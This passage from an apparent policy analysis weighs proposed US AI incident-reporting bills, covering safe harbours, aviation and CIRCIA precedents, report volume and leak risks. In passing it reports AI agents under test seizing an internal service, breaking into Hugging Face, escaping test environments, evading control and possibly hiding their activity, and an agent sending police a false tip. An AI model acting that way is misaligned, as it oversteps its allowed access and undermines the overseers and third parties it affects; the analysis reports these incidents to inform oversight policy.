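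This argument is much stronger for attacks on infrastructure than for discrimination or faulty medical software, where the victims rarely need a warning within days. It also holds only if an agency has people who can spot the connection. A reporting duty would not help with unnoticed incidents, which accounted for the longest delays in 2026.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September GovAI recommended seven changes to the reporting rules in the EU and the US states. It argued generally that the current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report serious events, that outsiders investigate them, or that other developers learn from them. The events of 2026 give a more specific reason for each change. Moran's bill would make some of the changes at the federal level.

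| Recommendation | Why it matters | Does Moran's bill do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | OpenAI's agents seized an internal service days before the Hugging Face break-in | Largely: a model's failed attempts count, and so do dangers that only luck averted |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under test | Largely, except for some behaviour that a test sets out to provoke |
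| Require independent investigations of the most serious events | OpenAI chose which dates METR's reviewers could examine | No |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had broken in | No |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Routine deletion can destroy logs before anyone discovers an incident | No, though Commerce could demand existing records |
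| Pilot a safe harbour for candid, early reports | Plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a frank account of a failure | Yes, as a permanent rule |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons | Other developers didn't hear about OpenAI's early warning signs | Partly: developers must describe the steps they are taking |

Attribution gets little attention in either bill's definition of an incident, but it could save a lot of time. If OpenAI's agents had carried some identifying mark in July, Hugging Face could have called the company as soon as it saw them. Such a mark would work best on agents that stray by accident, because attackers would remove it and an agent trying to hide its activity might too.

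### Candour and the safe harbour

As McGregor warned, a plaintiff's lawyer can use a candid report against the company that wrote it, and Hoefer observes that regulators and prosecutors could do the same. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also told Bloomberg Government that reporting could expose companies to litigation. Even when the law requires a company to report, its lawyers will still choose the words, so the report may be accurate but nearly useless.

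Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that supports a national database, takes the opposite view of litigation. She argues that companies in court have to show they acted reasonably, and that a company which reported incidents and learned from other companies' reports has documents to prove it did. This holds only if the company also fixed the problems it reported, because a report of a fault it left alone is evidence of negligence.

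The usual solution is a safe harbour, and Moran's bill contains a broad one. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that submitted it. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. The authorities could still use a report to deal with a danger or to punish violations of the reporting duty, and victims could still sue using facts they obtained elsewhere.

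Aviation provides the best evidence that this kind of protection brings in reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. NASA's confidential reporting system began soon afterwards.

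The system has received two million reports since 1975, or about 40,000 a year. Pilots have a reason to report, because the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty if they break a rule by mistake and send in a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and pilots don't qualify if the regulator has found them in violation during the previous five years.

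So people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when they gain from it. NASA can't calculate how common an error is from these voluntary reports, because it doesn't know how many mistakes go unreported. The reports are most useful for finding hazards that nobody was looking for. Aviation is a poor example for anyone who wants voluntary reporting alone, because aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of crashes and certain serious incidents.

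An aviation regulator can address pilots' main fear by promising not to take away their licences. The Commerce Department has less to offer AI companies, which fear lawsuits, bad publicity and losing customers, because it can promise very little about the last two.

Moran's safe harbour may also fail to cover a company's root cause analysis. It protects material that a company creates for the "sole purpose" of preparing a report, but engineers who investigate an incident usually want to fix the fault as well. A cautious lawyer might tell them to keep the official report separate from the investigation, or to write as little as possible, which would leave the company without knowledge it needs.

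In other respects the protection is probably too generous. Unlike the aviation waiver, it has no exception for deliberate or criminal conduct. It could also prevent Commerce from using what it learned from a report to impose new rules on the developer that filed it, unless those rules counted as preventing a risk. The more modest pilot that GovAI suggests would let officials find out how much protection companies need before Congress grants the full protection.

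The FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions, by contrast, provide for confidential handling but don't limit the use of a report in court. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, and those who did could also sue developers for violating the Act's reporting and transparency rules.

### Too many reports

Thierer also objects that a sweeping duty would burden companies and produce information that isn't very useful. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a similar complaint about New York's bill in 2025, warning that an unclear definition and a 72-hour deadline could lead to unnecessary reports that distract people from bigger problems.

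Moran's bill is open to this objection in two places. Its category for models that evade control has no minimum severity, so every attempt by an agent to get into a forbidden system could count. Its capability categories cover what a model can do rather than something that has happened. The best models can already help with serious cyberattacks, so a developer might have to report every new one it trains.

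Still, the number of reports may be manageable. If developers reported 1,000 escapes from test environments over one summer and an analyst spent four hours on each, the work would take 4,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for three months. NASA receives far more reports. But eight analysts is a lot for an office as small as the federal testing centre, and investigating even one serious escape could take weeks.

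The standard way to limit the volume of reports is to sort incidents into tiers. The Future Society would make reports compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. This would reduce the number of reports, but reporting the Hugging Face intrusion would have been voluntary. Tiers also require someone to judge an incident's severity before the facts are known. OpenAI's staff, for example, thought the alert of 27 June was not serious enough to stop a test.

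Varying the length of the report would be better than making the lower tier voluntary. When the US railway regulator copied aviation's voluntary system, few companies joined. A developer could send a few lines about a blocked escape and a full account of a seized server, and the agency could ask for more if the short notices showed a pattern.

### CIRCIA's slow start

The nearest US precedent for a broad duty is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, which Congress passed in March 2022. It requires companies in fields such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty begins only after CISA issues a final rule defining who must report and what.

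CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. The agency estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, produce about 210,000 reports by 2033, and cost industry and government a combined $2.6 billion. CISA then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

Because of these delays, CIRCIA can't yet show whether companies report candidly when required to or whether officials use the reports well. Even the figures for volume are forecasts, and they are a poor guide to a duty that would apply to a handful of AI developers. CIRCIA does show how long a duty can take to begin when Congress leaves the definition to an agency. A similar delay would be worse in AI because the field changes so quickly that ChatGPT did not exist four years before May 2026.

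Moran's bill has the same weakness, because nobody would have to report until Commerce decided which models to cover. The FRONTIER Act puts its definitions in the law itself, so the duty to report could start once Commerce set up a way to receive reports, and Commerce would have to do that within 180 days.

Definitions written into law become outdated. A law drafted in 2022 would probably have had no category for an agent that sends the police a false tip. Moran's bill addresses this by letting Commerce add new kinds of reportable event. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them, so Commerce could only narrow the group of companies that have to report. If smaller models became dangerous, as the Toronto worm suggests they might, Congress would have to amend the law to cover their developers.

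In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) similarly objects that Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for the outside evaluators of AI models or decide what counts as a safe model, and that it would override state laws that might otherwise fill the gap. Congress could avoid both problems by writing a workable definition into the law and letting the agency widen it later. Companies would be less certain about their future duties, but they would know their duties on the first day.

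### A guide for attackers

Moran's bill requires a report to describe any known attacker, method of attack, weakness and failed safeguard. A hostile state that stole a collection of these reports from the government would learn how to get past the defences of every major American AI developer. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans for chemical plants, although CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything.

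Both bills require secure handling. The FRONTIER Act limits access to staff who need to know, and Moran's bill exempts reports from federal and state public records laws. But each also sends reports to more people. Moran's bill sends ten members of Congress reports of the most urgent cases, when the weakness is least likely to have a fix. The FRONTIER Act would let any state's attorney general ask to receive reports.

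Greater secrecy would reduce the risk of a leak but make the reports less useful, since other developers can't fix a weakness they haven't heard about. One compromise is to leave the most dangerous material, such as the exact text of a jailbreak, with the developer and let investigators inspect it there. The central report would then contain enough to warn others but not enough to repeat the attack. This would not work if the agency didn't trust the developer to preserve the material honestly.

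### Several forms for one event

The people who write incident reports are often also trying to contain the incident. If Moran's bill became law with the state laws unchanged, and a developer discovered an incident on 1 March that met every threshold, the White House would expect to be told immediately. New York's report would be due on 4 March, the EU's on 6 March under the Code of Practice, Commerce's on 8 March and California's on 16 March. Each authority could ask for different facts, and the developer would have to keep its reports consistent while its understanding of the incident changed.

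A single portal could remove much of the duplication. Longpre and colleagues' form for AI flaws already lets a reporter send the same information to several recipients. A portal can't reconcile different definitions, though, so company lawyers would still have to work out which authorities should receive each report. A US portal also couldn't replace the EU's rules.

Many companies would prefer one federal law that overrides the states. OpenAI's 2026 framework would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and block the states from keeping their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Hashim reports that the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also override the three states' laws.

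If the state laws lost their force when a federal law passed, and the federal duty took as long to begin as CIRCIA's, American developers could go years with no duty to report AI incidents to anyone in the United States. Congress could prevent this with one sentence keeping the state duties in force until companies had to start reporting to Commerce.
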